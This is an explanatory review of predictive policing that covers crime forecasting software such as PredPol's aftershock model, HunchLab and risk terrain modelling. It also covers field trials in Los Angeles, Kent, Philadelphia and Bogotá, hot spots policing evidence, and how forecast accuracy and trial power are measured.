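# Predictive policing in practice: pilot trials, officer use and effects on crime

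## What crime forecasting software is and how police try it out

Predictive policing uses statistical forecasts of crime to decide where police go or whom they approach. A *place-based forecast* identifies the small areas most likely to have a crime in a given period, such as the next eight-hour shift, and police send patrols there. A *person-based list* ranks named people by their estimated risk of committing or suffering a crime, often a shooting, and officers then visit, warn or watch those near the top. Most field trials took place between 2011 and 2021, largely in the United States.

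Researchers know more about forecasts of where crime will happen than about lists of people. Lee and colleagues (2024) excluded the lists from their systematic review, *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing*, partly on ethical grounds. A patrol car on a block affects any one resident fairly little, whereas a list leads officers to a particular person who has not committed the predicted crime.

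Police were forecasting crime before companies sold software for it. On New Year's Eve 2003, police in Richmond, Virginia, used past records to forecast where people would fire guns, and moved their patrols to match. Random gunfire fell by 47% that night, though one night in one city proves little. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, held a symposium on predictive policing, and commercial products followed within a few years. At a June 2024 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the law professor Andrew Ferguson recalled that vendors and police chiefs had offered the tools as an objective way to manage officers and to answer complaints about racial injustice. Los Angeles and Shreveport, Louisiana, were among the early American test sites. In England, police in Trafford, Greater Manchester,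 mapped burglary risk, and Kent Police tried an American product. Dutch police built their own system in Amsterdam, and Montevideo, Uruguay, was an early site in Latin America. Many of the first programmes have since ended or changed form.

### One forecast, link by link

Suppose a house is burgled on Monday night and a police clerk records the type of crime, time and address. Overnight, a model combines that record with several years of others and scores every cell in a grid of the city. One early tool adapted its model from seismology, treating burglaries like earthquakes that make others likely nearby soon afterwards. Its cells were 500 feet square. The software flags the highest-scoring cells for the coming shift. Each flagged cell is called a *predicted area* (vendors say "box" or "mission grid") and is usually about the size of a city block. At roll-call on Tuesday, a sergeant hands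 out a map of these areas and asks officers to spend their spare time in them. An officer might park in one for 15 minutes, which could deter someone planning a break-in.

Any one of these links can break even if the others hold. The owner may never report the burglary, the model may flag cells where the risk is no higher than elsewhere, or the patrol car may arrive on time but park where potential offenders don't notice it. Later links have broken fairly often in practice. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 evaluations of focused patrol and related tactics and found that 21 reported some threat to carrying out the plan. Officers in a Philadelphia trial of forecasting software had trouble getting into the program. In Jersey City, squads resisted two programmes and did little in the first months. In Minneapolis,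 officers' holidays and a summer surge in emergency calls eliminated the difference in patrol time between the chosen places and the comparison places.

A year-end count of crimes doesn't show which step failed, so careful trials also record *patrol dosage*, the amount of police time spent in an area. This data now usually comes from satellite positioning in cars or radios. The tracking can also fail. In the English West Midlands, it broke down for the last 50 of a planned 150 days, and the analysis had to stop at day 100.

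### Why sending a car to a block might prevent anything

The case for forecasting software starts with the fact that crime clusters. Studies of American cities have found that about half of all recorded crime occurs at a small share of addresses and street corners, and newer work suggests that crime clusters to a similar degree across cities and over time. In Bogotá, 2% of street segments accounted for a quarter of recorded crime between 2012 and 2015 but received only 10% of patrol time. If police are going to patrol anyway, spreading them evenly seems wasteful.

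Another pattern is the *near repeat*, a short-lived rise in the risk of another crime close to a recent one. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe told the same National Academies workshop that, in the two weeks after a shooting in Philadelphia, another shooting within 400 feet was 33% more likely than expected. According to Ferguson, such patterns may occur because the same offenders come back or because the place has a weakness that attracts one offender after another. A place with a lasting weakness will show up on an ordinary map of last year's crime, so software that updates every day adds little there. Only a recently updated forecast can pick up the pattern left by offenders who return within days.

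The main theory of how a parked police car could reduce crime is deterrence, which holds that people hold back from a crime when they think they will probably be caught. A visible officer raises that expectation at one spot. In routine activity theory, a crime needs a likely offender and a suitable target to meet where no capable guardian is present, and the officer is a guardian. Under either theory, patrol can reduce crime without any stops or arrests.

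Police patrols may prevent crime or only move it. *Displacement* means crime moving to another place or time because police are present, though offenders may also switch to other targets or methods. *Diffusion of benefits* is the opposite, when crime also falls nearby or after the patrol has left. Both are possible in theory. A thief who needs money tonight will still need it two streets away. A fight outside a bar probably won't start again somewhere else. Nobody can measure displacement completely, since a displaced crime may turn up in a distant district or as a different offence, so most studies check only a ring of streets around the patrolled area.

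### What patrolling known hot spots achieves

*Hot spots policing* is based on the same reasoning and was in use long before anyone sold police forecasts. It concentrates patrols or other police work on the few places where much recorded crime has occurred. A criminologist or crime analyst maps these places, often using a year or more of past records, and the map changes slowly.

Hot spots policing has been studied extensively by the standards of criminology. Braga and colleagues pooled 78 tests from 65 studies, 27 of which were randomised trials, and 62 of the 78 tests reported noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. The combined effect size was 0.132 on Cohen's *d*, which measures the difference between treated and comparison places in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 counts as small. The effect was 0.109 in the randomised trials and 0.171 in the non-random comparisons. Adding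 patrol or enforcement had a smaller effect (0.108) than trying to change whatever made a place attractive to offenders (0.164), which matters because forecasting software mostly directs patrol.

An effect of 0.132 standard deviations means little to a police chief, and Braga and Weisburd (2020) argued in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?* that it is also misleading. Studies of places count crimes, and the standardized effect, *d*, changes with the unit of time or space used to divide the counts. Braga and Weisburd preferred a ratio of ratios. Suppose recorded crime falls from 100 to 80 in the patrolled places and from 100 to 95 in the comparison places. Dividing 0.80 by 0.95 gives 0.84, a relative reduction of 16%. That is also the average reduction they found across 60 tests, while the older method gave about 8% for the same tests. A 2026 book on hot spots reprints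 the analysis under the same title, with the same 16% figure and no new trials.

Sixteen per cent is probably an overestimate. When Braga and Weisburd kept only 18 randomised trials that had passed a stricter review, the reduction was 10.3%. In the 2019 review, journal articles reported an average effect of 0.200, compared with 0.060 for theses, reports and working papers. A statistical correction for missing studies lowered the overall figure to 0.103, still clearly above zero. Braga also disclosed having run three of the evaluations that found benefits. Every study included had to measure crime through official records, which depend on what people report and what officers write down.

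Across forty pooled tests, crime also fell in the surrounding streets, by an average of 0.086 standard deviations. Twenty-nine tests leaned towards diffusion, where the benefit spreads to nearby streets, and eleven towards displacement, where crime moves there instead. Only one test, a trial of foot patrol in Philadelphia, found statistically significant displacement.

This pool of hot spots studies includes several trials of forecasting tools, so citing research on hot spots as independent support for predictive policing, or the reverse, counts some studies twice. The largest statistically significant effect in the pool, 0.977, comes from the Trafford burglary maps, a forecasting tool that was not tested by random assignment.

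### The Bogotá experiment

Most of these studies were small, typically with fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, too few to detect a slight rise in crime on the surrounding streets. To address this, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) ran a larger trial with the city government of Bogotá, reported in *Place-based interventions at scale*. They randomly assigned 1,919 street segments (a segment is the stretch between two intersections) to extra patrol, better lighting and clean-up, both or neither. For eight months in 2016, police patrolled 756 segments for 77 minutes a day on top of the usual 92. According to CEBCP's *Micro Places*, an online catalogue of policing research, the plan was six visits a day of roughly 15 minutes. The city hired no extra officers. Patrols shifted their time within their own sectors, which had about 130 segments each, so the other segments lost little patrol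 time.

If thieves move from a patrolled street to a neighbouring one in the comparison group, patrol looks more effective than it is. Blattman and colleagues therefore sorted comparison streets by their distance from the nearest treated street, looked for changes within 250 metres and between 250 and 500 metres, and used unaffected streets further out as the baseline. They followed nearly 78,000 other segments within 250 metres in the same way, and surveyed about 24,000 residents to check whether extra patrol had changed people's willingness to report crimes.

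Crime on the treated streets fell by 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations, or about 100 crimes, but the fall was not statistically significant after allowing for spillovers. Tiny increases across tens of thousands of nearby streets added up to more than that, so the best estimate for the whole city was about 800 extra crimes, a rise of 2%. The uncertainty range around that estimate includes zero, but not a city-wide fall of more than 2 or 3%. Property crime rose by an estimated 990 offences, while violent crime fell by 177. Neither change is statistically significant alone, but the difference between them is, which fits the theory of motives rather well.

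On the treated streets themselves, the Bogotá experiment roughly agrees with the pool of 65 studies, but it casts doubt on the finding that neighbouring streets benefit. Braga and colleagues, who include Bogotá in their pool, objected that treated and untreated segments lay next to each other, which suggests contamination, and that the experiment counted robbery as a property crime rather than a violent one. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because the analysis measured distance street by street. A fairer reservation is that many Bogotá segments had only moderate crime and were hardly hot spots in the usual sense, though the same pattern appeared when the analysis kept only the worst few hundred.

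Other evidence is mixed. EGAP's research summary, *Hot Spots & Place-Based Policing*, notes that only 4 of the 65 studies come from the Global South, and that in Medellín, also in Colombia, patrols reduced only certain crimes, such as car theft. It also describes a trial in India in which drunk-driving checkpoints at random locations prevented more accidents than fixed ones, apparently because drivers learned where the fixed ones were. By contrast, *More than meets the eye*, a study of seven years of violent crime in three Texas cities, found a substantial city-wide fall in the one city that ran a two-year hot spots programme, compared with the other two. With only one treated city, chance or local factors are hard to rule out, but the result is consistent with Bogotá, where violent crime did not seem to move elsewhere.

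### What a forecast has to add

A map of the blocks with the most crime last year is already a forecast. It costs little, and sending patrols to such blocks seems to cut recorded crime there by about a tenth. Forecasting software is worth its price only if it improves on that map, for example by following near repeats from day to day or by using data that the analyst lacks. Ratcliffe made a similar comparison at the workshop, saying that the alternative to an algorithm is what police already do, including acting on sergeants' hunches, rather than no policing.

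In 2018, the US National Academies' committee on proactive policing concluded that there were too few rigorous studies to judge either crime forecasting software or the police tactics that go with it, and that predictive policing remained difficult to distinguish from hot spots policing (quoted in Taylor and Ratcliffe, 2020, *Was the pope to blame?*).

Whether the software picks better places than an analyst would is often confused with whether patrolling those places cuts crime. A trial of the software's picks has to send the same amount of patrol to the software's places and the analyst's, then compare the results. Researchers can also score both sets of places against past crimes. The usual measures are the *hit rate*, which is the share of crimes that fall inside predicted areas, and the *prediction accuracy index* (PAI), which divides the hit rate by the share of land those areas cover.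 Boxes that cover 2% of a city and catch 20% of its burglaries have a PAI of 10. A trial of patrol has to send extra cars to some predicted areas and leave other predicted areas alone. If crime falls more in the areas with extra cars, that is evidence that patrol works, but it may not show that the software helped, because the same cars might have done as well with last year's map.

A forecast's accuracy is harder to measure once police act on it. If a patrol deters a burglary in the forecast area, the forecast looks wrong even though it helped prevent the crime. Officers there may also record offences that nobody would have reported, which makes the forecast look more accurate than it was. Tests of accuracy therefore work best on days when no one acted on the forecast.

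### How to run a fair pilot

If a police department buys forecasting software in a year of high crime and crime falls the next year, the drop is weak evidence that the software worked, because places and years with unusually high crime tend to return towards normal anyway. A pilot needs a control group of places or days that show what would have happened without the software, and the safest way to form one is to choose them at random.

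Trials of forecasting software can randomise districts or days. The Philadelphia trial randomised 20 districts, assigning five to each of three ways of using the forecasts and five to ordinary policing. This keeps the groups separate, but with only five districts in each, a crime wave in one can distort the result. The Los Angeles trial randomised days, so that in each division the software set the patrol boxes on some days and an analyst set them on others. Comparing each division with itself removes most of the differences between neighbourhoods. But if Tuesday's patrol still deters people on Wednesday, the trial understates any difference between the two methods.

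The sound way to analyze a randomized trial is an *intention-to-treat comparison*, which compares groups as they were randomly assigned, whether or not anyone carried out the plan. Suppose that patrol cuts crime by 16% wherever it happens, and that officers reach only half the boxes on their sheet. The intention-to-treat figure will be about 8%, which is also what a chief would get by buying the product and managing officers in the same way. Counting only the boxes that officers visited can seem fairer to the software, and vendors sometimes prefer it, but it biases the comparison because officers choose which boxes to visit, perhaps the quiet ones or perhaps the ones where something is already going on.

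The biggest problem in these trials has been *statistical power*, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. City blocks are small and shifts are short, so even the worst blocks have no crime on most shifts. Ratcliffe said at the workshop that a 31% drop in property crime in the Philadelphia trial amounted to three crimes in three patrolled grids over three months. That implies about ten crimes without the patrol, and a count of ten commonly varies by three in either direction by chance.

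By a rough calculation, if crimes are independent random events and a trial compares two groups of equal size, it needs about 140 crimes in the control group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 31% cut in crime at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 16% cut, the average in Braga and Weisburd's pool, takes about 565. Testing whether software picks better places to patrol than an analyst does takes far more. If patrols cut crime by 16% in the analyst's boxes and 20% in the software's, a trial would need around 6,750 crimes in each group to detect the difference. Real crimes come in bursts, which pushes all of these numbers up. A pilot of a few months might therefore show that patrol works if the effect is large, but it is very unlikely to show that one good map is better than another.

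Taylor and Ratcliffe's Philadelphia trial had too little statistical power, even though the city's property crime rate exceeded those of Chicago and Los Angeles. They tried out four alternative designs on paper, and only the one with larger patrol areas reached acceptable power. But larger areas work against the purpose of the software, which is to direct police to the small places where crime is most concentrated. A Cincinnati study they cite found more concentration by address than by street block, and more by street block than in 2,500-foot squares. Larger areas also spread patrols more thinly and, as Taylor and Ratcliffe note, put more residents under extra police attention.

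### How much evidence there is

Lee and colleagues searched for English-language work published between 2007 and September 2022 and kept 161 documents. Of these, 155 only tested models on past crimes or looked for variables associated with crime. The other six were field tests, three of which checked whether crime had moved elsewhere. Five of the six reported some success, but Lee and colleagues concluded that the evidence was still too thin to say that the method works, and suspected that disappointing results had gone unpublished. Their suspicion is plausible, because 130 of the 134 studies that tested a model on historical data reported favourable results.

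Six overstates the number of relevant studies. The one in Lowell, Massachusetts, dates from 2008 and used emergency calls and officers' local knowledge to choose hot spots, with no forecasting software in the modern sense. The Nashville study concerned traffic crashes and gave no information on a control group, and the Cardiff study used hospital records to prevent injuries from violence. That leaves Indianapolis, Philadelphia and Shreveport. However, the review also excludes tools that rely on crime records alone, so it omits the Los Angeles trials of PredPol, the best-known product, which was inspired by seismology.

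An earlier literature review, published in 2019 from searches that ended in April 2017, had no such rule and still found little evidence. Its 37 publications included a favourable trial in Los Angeles and Kent, the null result in Shreveport and an inconclusive study of Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence. The review concluded that the case for the benefits rested more on plausible argument and anecdote than on systematic research. It also found no empirical evidence of the claimed harms, such as discrimination, mostly because hardly anyone had looked for it by 2017.

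## How the forecasts are made and how accurate they are

Forecasting programs differ in how they score the cells of a city grid. PredPol uses only past crime. HunchLab, its main American competitor, also uses many facts about each neighbourhood, and risk terrain modelling uses nearby features such as bars and bus stops.

### PredPol's aftershock model

The earthquake model that PredPol adapted is called the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, set out the version that they tried in Los Angeles and Kent. They divided each police division into squares of 150 by 150 metres, and for square $n$ at time $t$ they calculated the expected rate of crime, $\lambda_n(t)$:

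$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_n^i)}$$

$\mu_n$ is the background rate of the square, which differs between squares but stays constant over time. The software estimates it from the past 365 days of recorded crime. The sum adds a boost for each earlier crime in the same square, where $t_n^i$ is the time of that crime. The boost is largest immediately after the crime and decays exponentially. $\theta$ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off directly, and $\omega$ is the speed of the decay, so the average delay before an aftershock is $1/\omega$. $\theta$ has to stay below 1, because otherwise each crime would lead to at least one more on average and the chain would never die out.

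In an invented example, $\theta = 0.2$ and $\omega = 0.1$ per day, which means an average delay of ten days. A busy square has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, or about seven a year. Just after a burglary, its rate doubles to 0.04. The rate falls to 0.03 after a week and is almost back to 0.02 after a month. A quiet square has a background rate of 0.002, or less than one crime a year. A burglary there raises the rate to 0.022, which is higher than the rate in a busy square with no recent crime, but only for about a day.

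Nobody can tell by looking at a burglary whether it is an aftershock, so the software estimates the parameters by repeated calculation, a method called expectation-maximisation. It starts with guessed values and works out, for each crime, the probability that it belongs to the background and the probability that each earlier crime in the square set it off. From those probabilities it recalculates the parameters, setting theta to the estimated share of all crimes that are aftershocks and $1/\omega$ to their average delay. It repeats both steps until the values stop changing. In the trials the software did this every day at 4 a.m. and mapped the 20 highest-scoring squares in each division for each shift.

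The published formula counts only earlier crimes in the same square. A burglary across the road, in the next square, does not raise the forecast, although near repeats often happen at neighbouring addresses.

### HunchLab's decision trees

HunchLab, which the Philadelphia company Azavea built and then sold to ShotSpotter in 2018, takes many inputs for each 500-foot cell and uses machine learning to find which combinations went with crime in the past, without assuming a formula for how crime spreads. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) lists the inputs for the trial of 2015 and 2016. They included crime counts over six periods from 28 to 364 days, and over the last 3, 7 and 14 days to pick up near repeats. They also included the distance to schools, hospitals, bus stops and police stations, the time of day, week and year, and census figures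 such as income, rent, vacant homes and median age (but not race). The software can also use weather and sporting events, but did not in Philadelphia.

HunchLab uses gradient boosting, a method that builds decision trees one after another. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. The first question might be whether the cell had a burglary in the past fortnight, and the next whether more than half its homes are rented. The first tree predicts whether each cell will have a crime, and each later tree is trained to correct the remaining errors, for several hundred rounds. Too many rounds would fit the model to quirks of the old data, so the software tests its predictions on records held back from training and picks the number of rounds that does best on them. It then converts the scores into an expected number of crimes for each cell. Each type of crime has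 its own model.

Nobody can now tell which inputs mattered in Philadelphia, because the log files that recorded this disappeared when the product changed hands. Ratcliffe and colleagues also handicapped the software by making it name three cells in every police district every day, even in quiet districts, and by having it shuffle its choices slightly. They added the shuffling because officers in another city had complained that going back to the same places was boring.

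### Risk terrain modelling

The criminologists Joel Caplan and Leslie Kennedy of Rutgers University introduced risk terrain modelling, or RTM, in 2010. An analyst chooses a type of crime and a list of features that might attract it, and divides the city into cells about half a block long. The software tests each feature in several forms, such as a bar within one block, a bar within two blocks, or an unusual density of bars. A regression uses all of these forms to predict the number of crimes in each cell and drops the ones that add little. A second pass adds and removes features one at a time until it finds the best balance between fit and simplicity.

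The model gives each feature it retains a weight equal to its relative risk, then multiplies the weights to score each cell. If being near a bar triples the expected number of robberies and being near a bus stop doubles it, a cell near both scores six times as high as a cell near neither. A cell can therefore score highly even if no crime has been recorded there.

The method can also help explain why crimes happen where they do. In Newark, New Jersey, it showed that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots, and a housing organisation used the results to choose which lots to build on first, according to *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) by The Markup, an American newsroom that investigates technology. The drawback is that the map is the same on Tuesday night as on Wednesday morning, because bars and bus stops rarely move.

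### What the accuracy scores measure

Suppose that $N$ crimes happen in an area of size $A$, and that $n$ of them fall inside predicted areas with a combined size of $a$. Then

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{n}{N}, \qquad \text{PAI} = \frac{n/N}{a/A}, \qquad \text{PEI} = \frac{n}{n^*}$$

The *prediction efficiency index* (PEI) compares a forecast with the best one possible. It is the number of crimes in the forecast cells divided by $n^*$, the largest number that any choice of cells with the same total area could have contained. $n^*$ can only be known afterwards. Dividing the PAI by the highest PAI possible for that area gives the same result.

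In Maidstone, Kent, in early 2013, 60 of 615 crimes happened in the ETAS model's 20 squares, a hit rate of 9.8%. The squares covered 0.45 of the division's 393 square kilometres, or 0.11%. Dividing the unrounded figures gives a PAI of 85.2, so the squares had about 85 times as much crime as an average area of the same size. But Maidstone had only about five of these crimes per shift, so a perfect forecast with 20 squares could have included nearly all of them. The PEI was therefore only about 0.1.

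A forecast's *precision* is the share of predicted areas that actually have a crime. For an officer parked in one of the squares, it is the chance of a crime there on that shift. The test ran for 58 days with 40 squares a day, which makes 2,320 forecasts, and 60 crimes fell inside them. At most 2.6% of the forecasts came true, or about one in 39.

Precision is roughly the PAI multiplied by the chance of a crime in an average square. An average square in Maidstone had about a 1 in 3,300 chance of one of these crimes on a given shift, so a PAI of 85 gives a precision of about 1 in 39, or 2.6%.

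This also makes PAI a poor way to compare places. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the same model had a PAI of only 3.5 and a precision of about 1%. Maidstone's forecast squares were 2.6 times as likely to have a crime as Southwest's, but its PAI was 24 times as high. Much of the Maidstone division is countryside, so a forecast can get a high PAI there just by leaving out the fields.

### Silent tests in Kent and Los Angeles

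The best evidence on PredPol's accuracy comes from *silent tests*, in which researchers score forecasts that police have not acted on. In Kent, the software and a police analyst each placed 20 squares per 12-hour shift in the Maidstone and Sevenoaks divisions, and officers patrolled neither set. In Southwest, from May 2012 to January 2013, officers followed either the software's squares or an analyst's, chosen at random each day. Mohler and colleagues scored each set on the 117 days when officers were using the other. They also counted the crimes that would have fallen in the squares picked by a simple map, which ranked squares by the number of crimes in the past three or seven days.

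| Share of target crimes caught | ETAS | Analyst | 7-day map | 3-day map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| Sevenoaks | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Los Angeles Southwest | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.8% |

The software predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts. It also saved work, since the Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day on research before placing the squares. But the size of the advantage in Kent is uncertain. Mohler and colleagues used one-sided significance tests, which can detect only an advantage for the software. With the usual two-sided test, the Maidstone result has a p-value of about 0.06, which narrowly misses the conventional threshold for significance. The Southwest result is statistically stronger, but there the software and the analysts made forecasts for different days.

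The analysts' forecasts were about as accurate as a seven-day map, and in Los Angeles probably no more accurate than a three-day one. The Kent analyst focused on where known repeat offenders lived and spent their time, while the Los Angeles analysts put boxes on clusters of recent crimes.

However, a seven-day map is a weak baseline for the ETAS model, which uses a year of data. The natural comparison is a map of the past year's crime, the kind that hot spots policing has used for decades. Mohler and colleagues don't report this comparison for these tests, although they cite other work in which models like theirs outperformed maps of long-term hot spots.

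The ETAS squares hardly moved. In Southwest, 97% of them were selected again the next day, and 62% were still selected after 30 days, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's squares. PredPol was sold as a forecast that follows crime as it shifts, but the analyst's squares followed recent burglaries more closely. Most of the software's advantage probably came from the background rate, which reflects each area's long-term crime history, and little from the aftershocks, the short-term rise in risk after a crime. The published figures don't separate the two.

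Two of the paper's authors had co-founded PredPol and three others sat on its board of advisers, which is a reason for researchers with no stake in the result to try to repeat it.

### The 2017 forecasting contest

The National Institute of Justice's *Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge*, held in Portland, Oregon, drew 62 entries from 5 students, 42 small teams and 15 larger businesses. Entrants received five years of records of calls to the Portland police. They had to submit their maps by 28 February 2017 for crimes from 1 March onwards, so nobody could fit a model to the actual results. The forecasts covered four categories of call and five periods, from one week to three months. Entrants could flag between 0.25 and 0.75 of the city's 148 square miles, at most about half a per cent of the land.

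Hunt (2018), a scientist at the institute, reported in *NIJ's Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge* that accuracy varied a lot and that no single algorithm did well across all categories and periods. Entries with smaller cells, or with less land flagged in total, tended to have a higher PAI but not a higher PEI. A vendor can therefore raise its PAI by drawing smaller boxes, without getting closer to the best possible forecast. A police department that wants to track its accuracy over time has to keep the cell size fixed.

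George Mohler, the PredPol co-founder, and Michael Porter, a statistician, submitted one of the most successful entries, which won 9 of the 20 PAI categories among the larger businesses (*Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts*). Over three months their cells caught 1,253 of 8,480 street crimes, a PAI of 87, and 8 of 268 burglaries, a PAI of 17.6. In the first week one of their models caught a single burglary out of 20, which gave a PAI of 29.5. If that burglary had happened a street away, the PAI would have been zero. Such small counts help explain why nine small teams tied on efficiency in the one-week burglary forecast.

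The poor results for burglary are awkward because the aftershock idea seemed to fit that crime best. According to Hunt, repeat and near-repeat burglaries are less common than repeats of street crime and car theft, so a forecaster needs a longer period to do well.

The contest also supports the suspicion that older crime data matters. In one of Mohler and Porter's two models, the most useful input for forecasting street crime was the number of street crimes in the same cell 6 to 14 months earlier, which was more useful than the count for the last two months. Part of their accuracy came from rotating the grid to fit Portland's streets, which raised the burglary PAI from 13.6 to 18.1.

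More complex statistical methods sometimes improved the forecasts. Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable high-resolution forecasting of sparse spatiotemporal events with kernel methods*, described an entry that tied for first among the larger organisations. It combined smoothed maps of crime from successive past periods with a flexible model of how risk varies over space and time, then searched a huge number of settings, including the shape and angle of the cells, for the best combination. It clearly beat both ordinary smoothed maps and aftershock-type models, but the paper claims this only for sparse events such as burglary. The case for complex methods is weaker for more common crimes, where a good forecast would capture the most incidents.

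### Does risk terrain modelling beat a map of past crime?

Marchment and Gill (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk terrain modelling (RTM)*, collected 25 studies testing RTM's forecasts and could pool 16 of them. On average, the riskiest 10% of cells contained 44.7% of later cases, or a PAI of about 4.5. Among the studies that reported PAI directly, the median was 7.4, with a range from 1.7 for car theft in Salzburg to 41 for robbery in another study.

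The share caught varied widely around the average, from 22.5% to 85.1%. Almost all of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, as might be expected when they covered events as different as mafia killings in Naples and drink-driving crashes in Spain. Marchment and Gill included only peer-reviewed work and warn that disappointing results may have gone unpublished. The Newark Public Safety Collaborative, which funded the review, is based at Rutgers, where the method began.

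Several of the studies compared RTM with kernel density estimation, the standard tool of police analysts, which smooths past crimes into a heat map. The results were mixed. RTM was much more accurate for thefts from vehicles in Fukuoka, Japan. The heat map was more accurate for robberies in Milan and for homicides in Bogotá, where its PAI was 6.4 against RTM's 3.5. In Brooklyn, RTM had a PAI of 3.6 and the heat map 3.1, a difference too small to tell which was better.

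Combining the two methods appears to improve accuracy. In Brooklyn the cells that both methods flagged had an average PAI of 7.2, about twice that of either method alone. Some of that gain is probably real, since crime is more likely in a place with both past crime and risky surroundings. But the overlap covers less land than either map, and PAI tends to rise as the flagged area shrinks, so measuring how much the combination adds would require comparing maps that flag equal areas.

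A recent overview by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, ranks RTM above the closed commercial products, partly because anyone can see how it works. That seems a fair reason to prefer it, though the accuracy figures alone would not put it ahead of a heat map. R Street also concedes that it is hard to isolate what any algorithm adds to a well-drawn pin map.

### When there is hardly any crime to forecast

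Ratcliffe and colleagues scored HunchLab's forecasts in the five Philadelphia districts that continued ordinary policing in the summer of 2015, where officers never saw the forecasts. Average PAI ranged from 8 to 25 across districts. The day-to-day spread was about twice the average because the target was so small that one crime inside or outside the three cells could move a district's score from zero to 50 or more. About 40% of district shifts had no property crime, and the averages leave them out because PAI can't be calculated without a crime.

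The reported PEI values range from 0.18 to 0.33, but they deserve little weight because the stated spread in three of the five districts is wider than is mathematically possible for a score between 0 and 1.

The raw counts are easier to trust. Ratcliffe and colleagues added the cells next to each flagged cell, because a patrol car can't avoid driving through them. The enlarged forecast areas covered 6.8% of the land, and 68 of the 489 property crimes (13.9%) happened there, about twice as many as would be expected in randomly placed areas of the same size. That is one property crime in the whole patrolled area every six or seven shifts, compared with one violent crime every 19 shifts.

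Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, a town of about 54,000 people, paid for forecasts from PredPol (renamed Geolitica in 2021). Officials said the department never used them to direct patrols, so the forecasts' accuracy could be tested without patrols responding to them. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared 23,631 forecasts from February to December 2018 with the town's crime reports, leaving out the 129 where an officer had visited the box. A forecast counted as correct if a crime of the right type occurred in the box during the shift. The Markup used 600-foot boxes instead of 500-foot ones to make the test more lenient.

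Fewer than 100 of the forecasts came true, less than half a per cent. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary. The software forecast 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the types it covered. This hit rate of 10% is almost the same as the 9.8% in Maidstone that counted as a success.

The precision could never have been high, because Plainfield had about one such crime a day and the software issued 80 forecasts a day. Even a perfect forecaster making that many predictions would have been right no more than 2 or 3% of the time. When police in Elgin, Illinois, another customer, raised their officers' doubts, the company replied that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

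The Markup concluded that the forecasts were only slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map". A rough calculation suggests that this is about right for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, enough for some 465 boxes of the size The Markup used. With 139 robberies and aggravated assaults in 297 days, a randomly chosen box would have had about a 0.05% chance of one in a given shift. The software's forecasts for these crimes were right 0.6% of the time, about ten times as often. Its burglary forecasts were two or three times better than chance. Neither ratio is precise, because only 20 robberies and assaults and 8 burglaries matched forecasts.

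Random guessing is a weak baseline. A police chief deciding whether to subscribe would need to know whether a map of Plainfield's 2017 crimes would have predicted crime in 2018 as well as the software did, and The Markup did not test this.

The Markup also quoted the law professor Andrew Ferguson on the length of the forecasts. Each covered a shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes, although the original promise had been to put officers in the right place at the right time.

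### Newer models, same problem

Crime in small areas remains hard to forecast, even with more data and deep learning. Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli (2025), in *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting*, trained a neural network on crime records, census data and mobile-phone movements from 2019 to 2023 in Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia. It forecast which cells of 0.2 square kilometres, about nine times the size of a PredPol square, would have a crime in the next 12 hours. Even at that size, 98 to 99% of cells had no crime in a given 12-hour period.

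The network flagged more than 65% of the cells where a crime occurred, compared with less than 30% for two older methods, logistic regression and random forests. But fewer than one in ten of the cells it flagged had a crime. In Baltimore, where about 2% of cells have a crime in a given half-day, finding 65% of those cells at that precision means flagging at least one cell in eight, which is more than any police force could give special attention on every shift. The older methods flagged fewer cells, and the network's lead would be smaller if every method flagged the same number. Phone data improved precision slightly, and census data helped more.

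If a crime in a neighbouring cell also counts as a success, about half of the alarms were right. That is a far easier target, since a cell and its neighbours together cover about 1.8 square kilometres. The comparison also left out aftershock-type models. Albors Zumel and colleagues thought a fair comparison with those models would need a different version of their network. The 2025 result therefore neither replicates nor refutes the PredPol tests. Like them, it shows forecasts that are far better than chance but produce mostly false alarms, this time in four large cities and with much richer data.

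Mohler and Porter had already suggested that forecasters report precision alongside PAI, because officers lose faith in a tool that keeps sending them to places where nothing happens. False alarms can also affect residents. The criminologist David Weisburd, who had reviewed an early paper on the PredPol model, told The Markup that sending police to places without crime is destructive because encounters with police can go badly.

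### Why an accurate forecast may not cut crime

The accuracy of the forecasts limits how much crime patrols can prevent. In Maidstone 9.8% of the target crimes fell in the software's squares, so even patrols that prevented all of them would have cut the total by only 9.8%. If patrols instead prevented 16% of them, the average that Braga and Weisburd found for hot spots policing, the division would have had about 10 fewer crimes out of 615. With the analyst's squares it would have had about 7 fewer. Patrols using the software's squares would therefore have prevented perhaps three more crimes in 58 days, unless the benefit spread to nearby streets. Even a large ratio between hit rates can produce a difference in crime counts that is too small to detect, which is one reason to interpret the patrolled trial in Los Angeles with care.

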